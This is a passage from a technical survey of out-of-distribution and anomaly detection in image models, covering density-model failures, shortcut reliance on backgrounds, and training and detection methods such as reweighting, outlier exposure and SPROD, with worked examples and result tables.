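Researchers disagree about why density models fail. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to estimation error. Even infinitely many samples from CIFAR-10 should not include a house number, so the true density of CIFAR-10 at a house number should be zero, and a model that gives it a high likelihood is wrong. In the pixel example, a perfect model of bird photographs would give the boat a log-likelihood of minus infinity, so a penalty of only 50 nats is an estimation error.

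A popular but disputed approach starts from a peculiarity of high-dimensional distributions. The density of a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 31.6 units away from it. An input can therefore have a high density and still be unlike anything the distribution produces. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes checking whether an input belongs to the "typical set", where nearly all samples fall. This check would flag an input whose likelihood is suspiciously high. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the gap between the typical set and the region of high density.

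Zhang and colleagues object that this explanation requires house numbers to be possible, though very rare, samples of CIFAR-10. In that case, no detector could separate the two sets perfectly, and a wrong model could detect house numbers better than the true one. Li and colleagues add that the test depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. The central point of the Gaussian is very unusual in its distance from the centre, but perfectly typical in the average of its 1,000 coordinates, which is close to zero for nearly all samples.

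Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect density wouldn't be enough, because densities depend on how one describes the data. If $f$ is a reversible change of description, then in one dimension

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Suppose a measurement $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $2x$. The density is 1.8 at 0.9 and 0.6 at 0.3, so 0.3 looks more anomalous. If we record the cube of $x$ instead, the densities for the same two measurements become 0.74 and 2.22, and 0.9 looks more anomalous. If we record the square, every value has density 1 and none stands out. All three versions carry the same information, so Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a density can't identify anomalies without further assumptions about what counts as one.

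The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive everywhere, but a density of zero stays zero however one describes the data. If boats have zero density among bird photographs, the objection doesn't apply to the true density, though it still applies to flows and other models that give every image a positive density. The objection also concerns only continuous data. PixelCNN++ gives probabilities to discrete pixel values, and relabelling those values wouldn't change the probabilities. PixelCNN++ failed on house numbers anyway, so the choice of description can't be the whole explanation.

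### When a better density model detects worse

For Li and colleagues, the deeper problem is that a density answers a different question. To decide whether an input is OOD, one needs to know how probable it is under the alternative as well as under the training distribution:

$$\frac{p(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)} \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

A density model estimates only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Unlike the density, the ratio stays the same when the data are expressed in different coordinates, because the correction factor cancels. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik similarly defend likelihood ratios as a principled method, not just a fix for failing density models.

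Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the best density model is not the best detector. The familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0, the OOD data follow one with mean 2, and both have variance 1. The exact density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that wrongly places the familiar data's mean far below 0 gives lower scores to larger values and reaches 92.1%, the best possible result. It does better only because its mean is shifted away from the OOD data. If the OOD data had mean −2 instead, it would get 7.9%, while the exact density would still get 85.5%. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer a worse density model without knowing where the OOD data lie.

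Zhang and colleagues prove a more general limit. A detector reduces each input to a single number, so there is always a different distribution of inputs whose scores have exactly the same distribution as those of the familiar inputs. The detector does no better than chance at telling the two apart, so every detector needs some assumption about which inputs matter.

The experiments of Li and colleagues suggest that the conflict also occurs in practice. The Gaussian model of ImageNet features detected new classes better as its fit got worse. They also trained flows of several sizes on celebrity portraits and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows that fitted the portraits worst were poor detectors, but beyond some point a better fit made detection worse. A diffusion transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals but very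 poorly on close-up images of textures. Its error on the textures was low because it could often accurately restore noisy versions of images it had never trained on.

Part of the conflict comes from modeling details that don't matter for detection. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that captures the frequency of every breed makes a typical dog look far more anomalous than a cat. Someone looking for other species would want to model only "dog" and "cat".

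For boats on lakes, both sides are probably partly right. The model underestimates how improbable the boat is, which is an estimation error. But training maximizes the total log-likelihood, and in the pixel example a small gain on each of 900 background pixels adds more to that total than a larger gain on each of 100 object pixels. A model could therefore improve its log-likelihood a lot without getting better at detecting boats.

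### Detectors that are right for the wrong reasons

Label-free anomaly detectors can also score well on tests while depending on incidental features. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's gestures. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) looked for it in three kinds of detector, using altered handwritten digits and MVTec, a collection of photographs of factory products with and without defects. The first estimates density from distances to the training images. The second, an autoencoder, compresses and reconstructs an image and measures the error. The third, a one-class network, measures how far an image's features lie from a central point.

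For each detector, they computed which pixels contributed to the anomaly score, rated from 0 to 100 how well these matched a map of the actual defect, and subtracted that rating from the AUROC. A large difference means that the detector identified defective items mostly from something other than their defects. The density detector had an AUROC of 94.7% on wood, with a difference of 62.6, which implies a match of only about 32. It responded mainly to the wood grain, not to the small holes that made the pieces defective. The one-class network reached 96.4% on toothbrushes, with a difference of 76.0.

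Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the detectors' design rather than to correlations in the data. In high dimensions, for example, the distances from an image to all the training images become nearly equal. The density detector then approximately measures the distance to the average training image, and ordinary differences in wood grain add to that distance. They found that combining the three detectors worked better than using each one alone.

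Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied a detector that compares an image's pixels with those of its nearest training images. Much of its score came from fine, high-frequency detail in the background. They then switched to software that smooths the photographs properly when shrinking them. This improved the images, but the share of defective items that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, averaged over five product types. The smoothing removed the fine detail and so lowered the anomaly score of every image, including the defective ones.

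The F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. With a blur at the detector's input, it was 0.94 on the original images and 0.93 on the smoothed ones. PatchCore, a stronger detector that compares features of small image patches, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 without the blur, so deep features reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Subtracting what a generative model would change anyway

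Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Projection Regret*, use a generative model to ask how an image would look if it belonged to the familiar data. Their method has four steps:

1. Add a moderate amount of random noise to the image.
2. Remove the noise with a model trained only on familiar images. Choi and colleagues call the result a projection. It tends to keep the background but replace an unfamiliar object with a familiar one.
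3. Measure the difference between the image and its projection with a perceptual distance, which compares features of a neural network instead of raw pixels.
4. Treat the projection itself as an input, repeat the process, and subtract the second distance from the first.

The amount of noise matters, because too little leaves the image unchanged and too much produces an entirely new one. The last step corrects for slight changes the model makes to the background, which can hide a changed object in an image that is mostly background. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a model of churches was given a photograph of a bridge. The projection looked like a church, but the changed area was small, so the plain distance ranked the bridge as more familiar than a real church. Because the projection already looks familiar, the distance between it and its own projection mostly measures the changes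 the model makes to any image.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the new data, the plain distance had an AUROC of 66.7%. Subtracting the second distance raised it to 76.0%, and summing scores over several noise levels raised it to 77.5%. The best earlier method based on such models reached 62.0%. When the datasets were swapped, the new method scored only 57.7%.

Choi and colleagues also ran the coloured-digit test of Ming and colleagues at the strongest correlation. Their detector, which used no labels, accepted 4.2% of the new digits on familiar colours, compared with about 30% for the energy score, and its AUROC was 99.0%. But the Gram score had already accepted only 4.33% on this test, and a digit on a flat colour is much simpler than a photograph. An empty lake could be harder to detect, since a model trained on bird photographs might reproduce it accurately without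 adding a bird.

### Filtering out the background's directions

Methods for factory inspection more often target the opposite error, in which a detector flags a defect-free item because its background or lighting has changed. *NFAD* (nuisance-filtered anomaly detection; Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) removes the effect of such changes from the anomaly score. It trains a network, on normal images only, to predict the features of a large pretrained network, and uses the prediction error as the anomaly signal.

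Cao and colleagues alter normal photographs without changing the object. They adjust brightness, contrast and colour, or fill the area around the object with another colour or with noise. They then compare each photograph's features before and after to find the directions in which these changes move the features. They keep the 16 strongest directions for lighting and the 16 strongest for backgrounds, and remove all 32 from the 768-dimensional prediction error. This needs no defective examples and no photographs from the new conditions.

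The method was trained on photographs of aero-engine blades taken under one set of conditions and tested on photographs taken under others. Its AUROC was 91.0%, compared with 84.6% for the best competing method and 86.7% for the same detector without the filter. It reached 95.6% when the background changed but only 86.0% when the viewpoint changed, a change the altered photographs don't imitate. On MVTec, where conditions hardly vary, the filter raised the AUROC from 98.3% to 99.0%.

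The filter also removes much of the defect signal. On the blades, the 32 removed directions contained about 42% of the squared prediction error for both defective and normal patches, compared with 4% for random directions. The direction that best distinguished the two groups' averages lay 58% within the removed directions. The method still works because the filter shrinks the errors of defective and normal patches by similar proportions, so the contrast between them changes by less than 5%.

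These results concern defects on a known object, not new objects in familiar places. The filter could help with boats on lakes if variation in the water hides the boat, as in the pixel example. But it might also remove the features that distinguish a boat from a bird, and the blade experiments don't show how much contrast would remain.

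## Can training make a model's novelty scores ignore the shortcut?

Training can weaken a shortcut's effect on novelty scores, but usually only with information from outside the labelled training images. In the best-documented case, weighting bird photographs by their known backgrounds raised the energy score's AUROC on Waterbirds from about 82% to 87%. More general methods, which aim to make classifiers work in every environment, brought almost no gain.

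### Five methods that barely helped

Ming and colleagues retrained their Waterbirds and CelebA networks with five such methods:

- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best possible one in every environment.
- Risk extrapolation (REx) adds a penalty when the loss differs between environments.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (GDRO), the method Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the loss of the worst-performing group of examples instead of the average loss.
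- Domain-adversarial training (DANN) shapes the features so that a second network can't work out which environment an image came from.
- The conditional version (CDANN) does the same within each class separately.

They then scored the spurious OOD inputs with the energy score, as before. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Waterbirds FPR95 (r = 0.7) | Waterbirds AUROC | CelebA FPR95 (r ≈ 0.8) | CelebA AUROC |
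|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.22 | 80.98 | 71.28 | 82.04 |
| IRM | 72.41 | 81.29 | 70.09 | 82.66 |
| GDRO | 70.79 | 82.94 | 68.77 | 83.39 |
| REx | 73.83 | 81.25 | 72.43 | 81.88 |
| DANN | 72.81 | 81.11 | 70.01 | 82.30 |
| CDANN | 72.37 | 82.13 | 69.87 | 82.93 |

GDRO did best on both datasets, but its two-point AUROC gain on Waterbirds is about 0.6 standard errors. Every method still accepted more than two thirds of the spurious inputs. The Waterbirds networks all classified 96% to 97% of familiar images correctly, but that accuracy doesn't show whether any had stopped using the background.

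### Why the background survived

Zhang and Ranganath argue that the classifiers probably still used the background, largely because it never varied within an environment. One environment held the photographs with water backgrounds and the other held those with land backgrounds.

Suppose a training set has 200 waterbirds and 800 landbirds, with 90% of each in their usual setting. Then 180 waterbirds and 80 landbirds are on water, and 20 waterbirds and 720 landbirds are on land. From the background alone, a classifier should give "waterbird" a probability of 69% on water and just under 3% on land. A classifier that starts from these probabilities and adjusts them based on the bird makes the best possible predictions in both environments, so it satisfies IRM's requirement while still relying on the background. Ordinary training leads to the same classifier. REx has a similar weakness, because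 a low loss on water doesn't restrict what the classifier does on land.

Both methods need environments that differ in how the background relates to the label. For example, 90% of waterbirds might be on water in a coastal collection and 60% in an inland one. IRM can still fail if the environments are too few or too similar. Ming and colleagues' lemma describes such a case, in which a blend of scenery features predicts the label equally well in every environment. These objectives are also hard to optimise.

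DANN can remove useful features. In the example, 90% of waterbirds are on water, compared with 26% of all birds. Any feature that identifies waterbirds therefore also helps predict the background, so the penalty pushes the network to discard it. CDANN avoids this problem, but Zhang and Ranganath show that it yields a less robust classifier than their method under some changes in how backgrounds are paired with labels.

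GDRO's effect depends on how the groups are defined. Ming and colleagues describe groups defined by both label and background, so that waterbirds on land form a separate group. Zhang and Ranganath point out that the software library behind the experiments requires every class to appear in each environment, which implies groups defined by background alone. GDRO would then optimize only over different mixes of water and land photographs, and water would predict "waterbird" equally well in all of them. Even with the right groups, GDRO does not push the classifier to improve on the other groups once the worst one stops improving. That matters for detection because a confidence score works best when the classifier is as confident as possible on all familiar images.

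### Reweighting the training examples

Zhang and Ranganath's alternative gives each training example a weight that depends on its label $y$ and its shortcut value $z$, here the background:

$$w(y, z) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)}$$

The numerator is the share of the class in the whole training set, and the denominator is its share among images with the same background. Rare pairings get large weights and common ones get small weights. For the 1,000 birds in the example, the weights come directly from the counts:

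| Group | Images | $p(y)$ | $p(y \mid z)$ | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 180 | 0.2 | 180/260 | 0.29 | 52 |
| Waterbirds on land | 20 | 0.2 | 20/740 | 7.40 | 148 |
| Landbirds on water | 80 | 0.8 | 80/260 | 2.60 | 208 |
| Landbirds on land | 720 | 0.8 | 720/740 | 0.82 | 592 |

After weighting, 26% of the waterbirds (52 of 200) and 26% of the landbirds (208 of 800) are on water. The overall shares of waterbirds and of water photographs are unchanged, but the background no longer predicts the label, so training on the weighted loss no longer rewards using it.

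The weighted distribution also has a theoretical advantage. The best classifier for it has the best worst-case performance across the family of distributions that differ from the training data only in how backgrounds pair with labels. This holds if the image itself reveals the background, as a photograph does, and the family is varied enough. Reweighting can aim for this classifier with data from only one member of the family, whereas IRM needs data from several.

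Weighting can't help, though, if no waterbird ever appeared on land, because there would be no photograph to weight. In the example, 20 photographs count as much as 148, so the network could memorise them. Once a network fits every training image almost perfectly, the weights also have little loss left to act on. Zhang and Ranganath apply the weights to the validation loss too, and keep the version of the network that does best on it, which should help against memorisation.

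Undersampling, an alternative to reweighting, discards images until each class has equal numbers on each background. In the example, that would leave 200 of the 1,000 photographs. On Waterbirds at r = 0.9, undersampling matched reweighting for output-based detection but did worse for feature-based detection and for classification.

### Removing the background from the features

Reweighting removes the reward for using the background, but the features may still contain it, and a distance score uses all the features. For feature-based detection, Zhang and Ranganath therefore add a penalty to the weighted loss:

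$$\mathcal{L}_{p_{\perp}}(f(x); y) + \lambda\, I_{p_{\perp}}(z;\, \phi(x), y), \qquad I_{p_{\perp}} = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\perp}}\!\left[\log \frac{p_{\perp}(z \mid \phi(x), y)}{p_{\perp}(z)}\right]$$

Here $p_{\perp}$ is the weighted distribution and $\phi(x)$ is the internal features. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the features and the label together reveal about the background. To estimate it, a second network, the critic, predicts the background from the features and label. If half the weighted images are on water and the critic gives the correct background a probability of 90% every time, the estimate is $\log(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.59. If the critic can't do better than 50%, the estimate is zero.

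The penalty includes the label because a critic without the label can miss background information in the features. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common, and one feature is 1 when the bird is in its usual setting and −1 otherwise. This feature alone gives no information about the background, because a value of 1 could mean a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. Together, the feature and the label determine the background. An image of an empty lake could then share feature values with familiar birds. In tests on Waterbirds, a penalty without the label did worse than the joint one.

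The independence must also hold under the weighted distribution, not the original one. In the unweighted example, a feature that perfectly identifies the bird raises the probability of a water background from 26% to 90% for a waterbird and lowers it to 10% for a landbird. A penalty on the original data would discourage the model from using that feature, which is the problem with DANN. Under the weights, the probability of water is 26% for both kinds of bird, so a feature that identifies the bird adds nothing to the penalty.

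The penalty adds a lot of computation to training, because the critic needs an update after every training step of the main network. Scoring new images takes no more computation than before. With $\lambda = 1$, the features still contained some information about the background, and Zhang and Ranganath suspect that removing more of it would help further.

### How much detection improved

On Waterbirds at r = 0.7, the energy score's AUROC averaged 82.14% with ordinary training and 86.86% with reweighting over four random seeds. The gain is about 2.1 times its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The evidence that reweighting beats GDRO, which reached 82.94% in Ming and colleagues' experiment, is weaker.

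Reweighting probably can't do much more than this, because it imitates a dataset in which the background doesn't predict the label. Ming and colleagues trained a network on such a dataset (r = 0.5) and got an AUROC of 88.54%, but the network still accepted most of the empty scenes.

Zhang and Ranganath found that reweighting also improved softmax-based detection on coloured MNIST and CelebA, while detection of non-spurious inputs stayed the same or improved. Reweighting with the independence penalty generally improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance. It didn't help on coloured MNIST, which they suggest is because the digit only partly predicts the class in their version of the task. On CelebA at r = 0.9, the results varied too much between runs to show a gain. The penalty with softmax scores, and plain reweighting with the Mahalanobis distance, didn't help as consistently.

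Background labels are unnecessary if something in the image can substitute for them. When objects are centred, the outer border of the image shows mostly background, so a classifier trained to predict the label from the border alone can estimate $p(y \mid z)$ for the weights. On Waterbirds, detection with this substitute was about as good as with the true background labels. A copy of the image with its pixels shuffled could similarly capture low-level statistics such as colour. However, the designer still needs some idea of what kind of shortcut exists. For example, the border would not capture gender in CelebA.

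### Training on images without the object

Even with perfect weights, the training images give the network little reason to represent whether a bird is present. Outlier exposure addresses this more directly by adding OOD images to the training set. Li and colleagues write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\, \ell(f(x), y) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\, \ell(f(x'), y_u)$$

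where $y_u$ gives every known class the same probability. With two kinds of bird, the network learns to answer 50/50 on the outliers. The outliers usually come from another dataset, but the most relevant ones for a boat on a lake would keep the lake and lack a bird. Several methods make such images, or something close to them, from the training set itself.

In *Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kim, Kong and colleagues (2023) start from a trained classifier. They compute a class activation map, which estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction, and erase the parts that score above a threshold. They fill the hole with colours from its edges. A small rejection network, attached to the classifier's last feature maps, then learns to separate the original photographs from the altered ones. The classifier doesn't change,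 so its accuracy on accepted images stays the same.

The rejection network could cheat by recognising the blurry filled-in areas. To make this harder, Kim and colleagues replace half of the altered images with a patch taken from the part of the image farthest from the filled-in area. They measured the contribution of each step on STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using several standard OOD collections:

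| How they made the outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Erase a random area | 83.35% |
| Erase the areas that drove the prediction | 84.28% |
| Also fill the hole from its edges | 87.76% |
| Also use distant background patches | 89.50% |

Locating the object contributed less than one point, while filling the hole and adding the patches contributed more than five. So making the outliers look natural seems to matter more than removing exactly the right pixels.

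In *BackMix*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) do the reverse, keeping the object and its label but replacing the background with patches from other images so that the background no longer predicts the label. They tested the principle on photographs from COCO, a collection with hand-drawn object outlines, using 12 familiar and 6 new classes. They trained one classifier on the original photographs and another on familiar objects pasted onto backgrounds from other images. The table gives the AUROC of the softmax score.

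| Familiar test images | New-class test images | Trained on original photographs | Trained on swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | Original photographs | 67.2% | 69.5% |
| Objects on swapped backgrounds | Original photographs | 59.0% | 83.6% |
| Original photographs | iNaturalist plants and animals | 74.9% | 85.6% |

The largest gain was on the opposite problem, familiar objects in unfamiliar settings. The first row is closest to the boat problem because both sets of photographs come from the same collection, and its gain was only 2.3 points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell from 80.1% to 76.4%. A classifier trained on objects pasted onto plain grey got only 17.9% of ordinary photographs right, presumably because it had never learned to ignore a background.

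Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use an image generator to replace the object. They add a random amount of noise to a training photograph and let the generator, Stable Diffusion, remove it again under three instructions:

1. In the regions that respond most to the original label, such as "barn", steer away from that label.
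2. In the regions that respond least, steer towards the original image's content, which keeps the background.
3. In the regions that respond most to a new label, such as "airliner", steer towards the new label, but leave the background regions alone.

The classifier then trains on the photographs with their labels and on the altered images with the uniform target. An extra term reduces the information shared by the features of an altered image and its original. With 200 ImageNet classes as familiar data, the energy score's AUROC on two sets of similar-looking new classes rose from 82.50% to 88.38%, and classification accuracy stayed about the same. Exposure to real outliers gave 84.84%. The AUROC fell to 84.56% when Yoon and colleagues left out the second instruction, which was to keep the background. The new labels came from the other 800 ImageNet classes, but labels from general web captions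 did almost as well, at 87.33%.

Another method needs less computation because it works on the features instead of the images. In *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) apply the final classifier separately to each position in the last feature map. Positions where the true class gets a probability below a small threshold, such as 1%, count as background. Further training then penalises long feature vectors at those positions, so that the background contributes less to the logits. With 100 ImageNet classes as familiar data, the energy score's average FPR95 over four OOD collections fell from 59.85% to 33.36%. The method worked best on the two collections of natural scenes, which share many backgrounds with the familiar photographs.

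These results are encouraging, but Kim, Yoon and Ye and their colleagues ran their main tests on general OOD collections, not on datasets with a known strong shortcut. Such a shortcut could break the methods that rely on the classifier to find the object. If a classifier recognises waterbirds mostly by the water, its activation map will highlight the water. Erasing the highlighted area would leave the bird in place, and the rejection network would learn to reject waterbirds without water, which are the minority group. In Ye and colleagues' method, patches of water would get a high probability for "waterbird", so they would not count as background. BackMix could have the same problem, because it uses activation maps outside the COCO experiment. The generator in Yoon and colleagues' method finds the object using what it has learned about the label, without relying on the classifier, so it should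 be less vulnerable.

### What outlier exposure costs

Li and colleagues tested how well outlier exposure carries over to other kinds of OOD input by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with photographs of 597 other classes as outliers. Detection of new classes improved on most test collections but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. Accuracy on familiar classes was lower than with ordinary training, by more than 10% under changed conditions. A network that has learned to be uncertain about a wide range of images also becomes uncertain about familiar objects that look unusual, so outlier exposure can make a detector more likely to mistake them for new classes.

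Giving the outliers a class of their own has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "unseen" class. It recognised bottles and cans as unseen but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

The same limit probably applies to synthetic outliers. Training on lake images with the bird erased should help a detector catch empty lakes, but not necessarily lakes with boats. Outliers with replaced objects, such as those of Yoon and colleagues, are more like the boat images, but a detector might still do best on objects similar to the ones the generator drew.

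### Training classifiers to disagree

Another approach makes use of the fact that more than one rule can fit the training data, such as one based on the background and one based on the bird. In 2022, Pagliardini and colleagues proposed in *Agree to Disagree* to train a first classifier as usual, and then a second that fits the same labels but gives different answers on a set of unlabelled images. For two classes, the second classifier's extra loss on each unlabelled image is

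$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two classifiers' probabilities for "waterbird". If both are 0.9, the loss is about 1.71. If the second classifier answers 0.1 instead, the loss falls to 0.20. A second classifier that used the background too would agree with the first one everywhere, so the loss pushes it towards the bird.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, from the same year, Lee, Yao and Finn train several classifiers together and reduce the mutual information between their predictions on unlabelled images from the intended setting. A person then picks the best classifier using a few labelled examples.

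Both methods need unlabelled images in which the bird and the background point to different answers, such as waterbirds on land. If nearly all the images have the usual pairing, the two rules agree on them, and the only way to disagree is to get some birds wrong.

Novelty detection also depends on how the classifiers are used after training. Suppose one relies on the background and the other on the bird. For an empty lake, the first gives "waterbird" 95% and the second 50%, averaging about 73%. For a waterbird on land, they give 5% and 95%, averaging 50%. A detector that used the average confidence would rank the empty lake as more familiar than the real bird. Keeping only the bird classifier avoids this, so the selection step of Lee, Yao and Finn is important.

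Disagreement between two classifiers on ordinary outliers helps little by itself. Yoon and colleagues' comparison includes an older detector that uses the discrepancy between two classifiers trained with real outliers as extra data. Its AUROC on the similar-looking new classes was 83.62%, compared with 83.34% for an ordinary classifier's softmax score.

### How much outside information training needs

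The methods differ in what they take from outside the labelled training set:

| Method | Additional information |
|---|---|
| IRM, REx, DANN, CDANN | The environment each image came from |
| GDRO | The background of each image, to form the groups |
| Reweighting, with or without the independence penalty | The background of each image, or a part of the image that can stand in for it |
| Ordinary outlier exposure | Real images of other classes |
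| Key-feature replacement, BackMix, local background features | None, but the classifier must already attend to the object |
| Nuisance-aware diffusion outliers | An image generator trained on web images, and names of classes outside the training set |
| Classifiers trained to disagree | Unlabelled images that break the usual pairing, and for Lee, Yao and Finn also a few labels |

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, examine how much a training method can learn from environment labels alone. In their linear model, a few directions in the feature space contain the true signal and the rest contain features like scenery, which can follow the label more strongly in some environments than in others. They prove that if the scenery follows the label equally strongly in every environment, no amount of data is enough to identify the true signal. For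 example, if 90% of waterbirds are on water in one collection, adding a second collection with the same percentage does not help.

When the environments do differ, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of dimensions of the true signal, $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments and $\gamma$ the size of the difference between them. Half the difference requires four times as many examples, while half the environments requires only twice as many. The formula assumes that the differences cover all the scenery directions. Guaranteeing this takes at least $d-k+1$ environments, which would be 503 for a network with 512 features and 10 dimensions of true signal. Fewer can be enough if the scenery varies in only a few directions.

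Zhou and colleagues answer the question in their title with a conditional no. They construct problems with as few as two environments and a single direction of true signal. An exhaustive search can find that direction from a reasonable number of examples, but it takes exponential time. Any fast algorithm that found it would solve a sparse-recovery problem that they assume no fast algorithm can solve. This assumption is motivated by a well-known hard problem, finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network, but they state that it doesn't follow from existing results about that problem. Their proof covers only the worst case.

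Fast methods can succeed when the problem has helpful structure, such as a shortcut whose correlation with the label varies visibly between environments. Zhou and colleagues think Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured MNIST roughly meet this condition, so computational hardness probably does not explain the failures in Ming and colleagues' experiments. When Zhou and colleagues ran their own tests on Waterbirds with a strong shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 68% with ordinary training, 74% with IRM and 79% with GDRO. The same methods can thus make a classifier depend less on the background, which fits Zhang and Ranganath's view that the setup was at fault. But Zhou and colleagues measured only classification in these tests, so it is unknown whether novelty scores would also improve.

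## Which detectors help without retraining or knowing the shortcut?

The best-supported option measures distances in the features of a frozen, broadly pretrained network and gives each class several reference points instead of one. Zohrabi and colleagues built such a detector, SPROD (spurious-aware prototype refinement), which needs only the training images and their class labels. It averaged an AUROC of 85.0% on their five spurious OOD datasets, compared with 80.3% for nearest neighbours, the best of the eleven older detectors. SPROD still accepted about half of the spurious inputs.

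### Splitting each class by its mistakes

SPROD takes the features of a pretrained network and scales them to length one, as the nearest-neighbour score does. It then works in three stages:

1. Compute the mean feature vector of each class.
2. Classify every training image by its nearest class mean. Within each class, separate the images that this rule gets right from those it assigns to another class, with one group for each wrong answer. Compute the mean of each group.
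3. Reassign each image to the nearest group mean within its own class, then recompute the group means once.

The score of a new image with scaled features $z$ is the negative distance to the nearest group mean $\mathbf{p}_g$ of any class:

$$S_{\text{SPROD}}(x) = -\min_{g} \lVert z - \mathbf{p}_g \rVert_2$$

The second stage assumes that classification errors reveal the shortcut. If a waterbird is misclassified as a landbird using the class means, it is probably pictured on land, so nobody has to label the backgrounds.

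Suppose each image has two features, one for the bird (positive for waterbirds) and one for the background (positive for water). For simplicity, we omit the scaling to length one. The training set has ten waterbirds: eight on water at (1, 2), one in a forest at (1, −2) and one on a muddy bank at (1, −0.5). It also has ten landbirds with the same values but every sign reversed.

The waterbird mean is (1, 1.35) and the landbird mean is (−1, −1.35). The forest waterbird is closer to the landbird mean, so it gets its own group. The waterbird on the muddy bank is classified correctly and stays with the other eight, giving that group a mean of (1, 1.72). In the third stage, the muddy-bank bird moves to the forest bird's group, which is now closer. The final waterbird groups have means (1, 2) and (1, −1.25).

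The table gives the distance from each image to the nearest mean. An empty lake is at (0, 2).

| Image | One mean per class | After the split | After reassignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Waterbird in a forest | 2.10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Waterbird on a muddy bank | 1.85 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Empty lake | 1.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With one mean per class, a threshold loose enough to accept every bird also accepts the lake. This is still true after the split, because of the bird on the muddy bank. After reassignment, every bird is closer than the lake, although the lake's distance has fallen slightly. The detector improves because the birds on land now look familiar, which allows a stricter threshold.

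### How much SPROD gains

The next table compares SPROD with the best older detector on each dataset, using the same ResNet-50 features.

| Dataset | SPROD AUROC | Best older detector's AUROC | SPROD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.8% | 98.6% (nearest neighbours) | 4.7% |
| CelebA | 61.6% | 57.8% (Mahalanobis) | 93.7% |
| UrbanCars | 97.4% | 91.8% (Mahalanobis) | 19.0% |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 82.1% | 81.9% (relative Mahalanobis) | 70.1% |
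| Spurious ImageNet | 85.3% | 85.2% (GradNorm) | 58.0% |

On three of the datasets, SPROD practically ties with the best older detector, but a different detector comes second each time, and a designer wouldn't know in advance which to pick. SPROD's main advantage is that it does well everywhere the others do well. It does poorly on CelebA, where it accepts bald heads about as often as a detector that scores images at random.

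Splitting classes by mistakes explains only a small part of SPROD's lead over nearest neighbours. Zohrabi and colleagues also tried ordinary clustering, which divides each class into the same number of groups without using mistakes, and it averaged 84.2%. It fell furthest behind SPROD on CelebA, where it scored 57.3%, and did slightly better than SPROD on Spurious ImageNet. Repeating the third stage until the groups stopped changing gave 84.6%. On Waterbirds without a correlation (r = 0.5), even a single mean per class was competitive.

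The form of the score matters more. When Zohrabi and colleagues kept the same features and group means but applied a softmax to the negative distances, detection became substantially worse, especially on the datasets with two classes. The softmax depends only on differences between distances, so an image far from both classes, at distances 10 and 14, gets a top probability of 98%, while a familiar image at distances 0.5 and 2.5 gets only 88%. Detection worsened less on datasets with many classes, which is consistent with output-based scores doing better on those datasets.

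### When the training data contain no exceptions

If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, the class means may classify every image correctly, and in that case SPROD splits nothing. In the example, the means would be (1, 2) and (−1, −2). A new waterbird in a forest would be at distance 2 from the nearest mean and an empty lake at distance 1, so the detector would flag the bird before the lake. No rule could fix this from the training images and labels alone, because the two features always occur together and nothing in the data shows which one is the bird.

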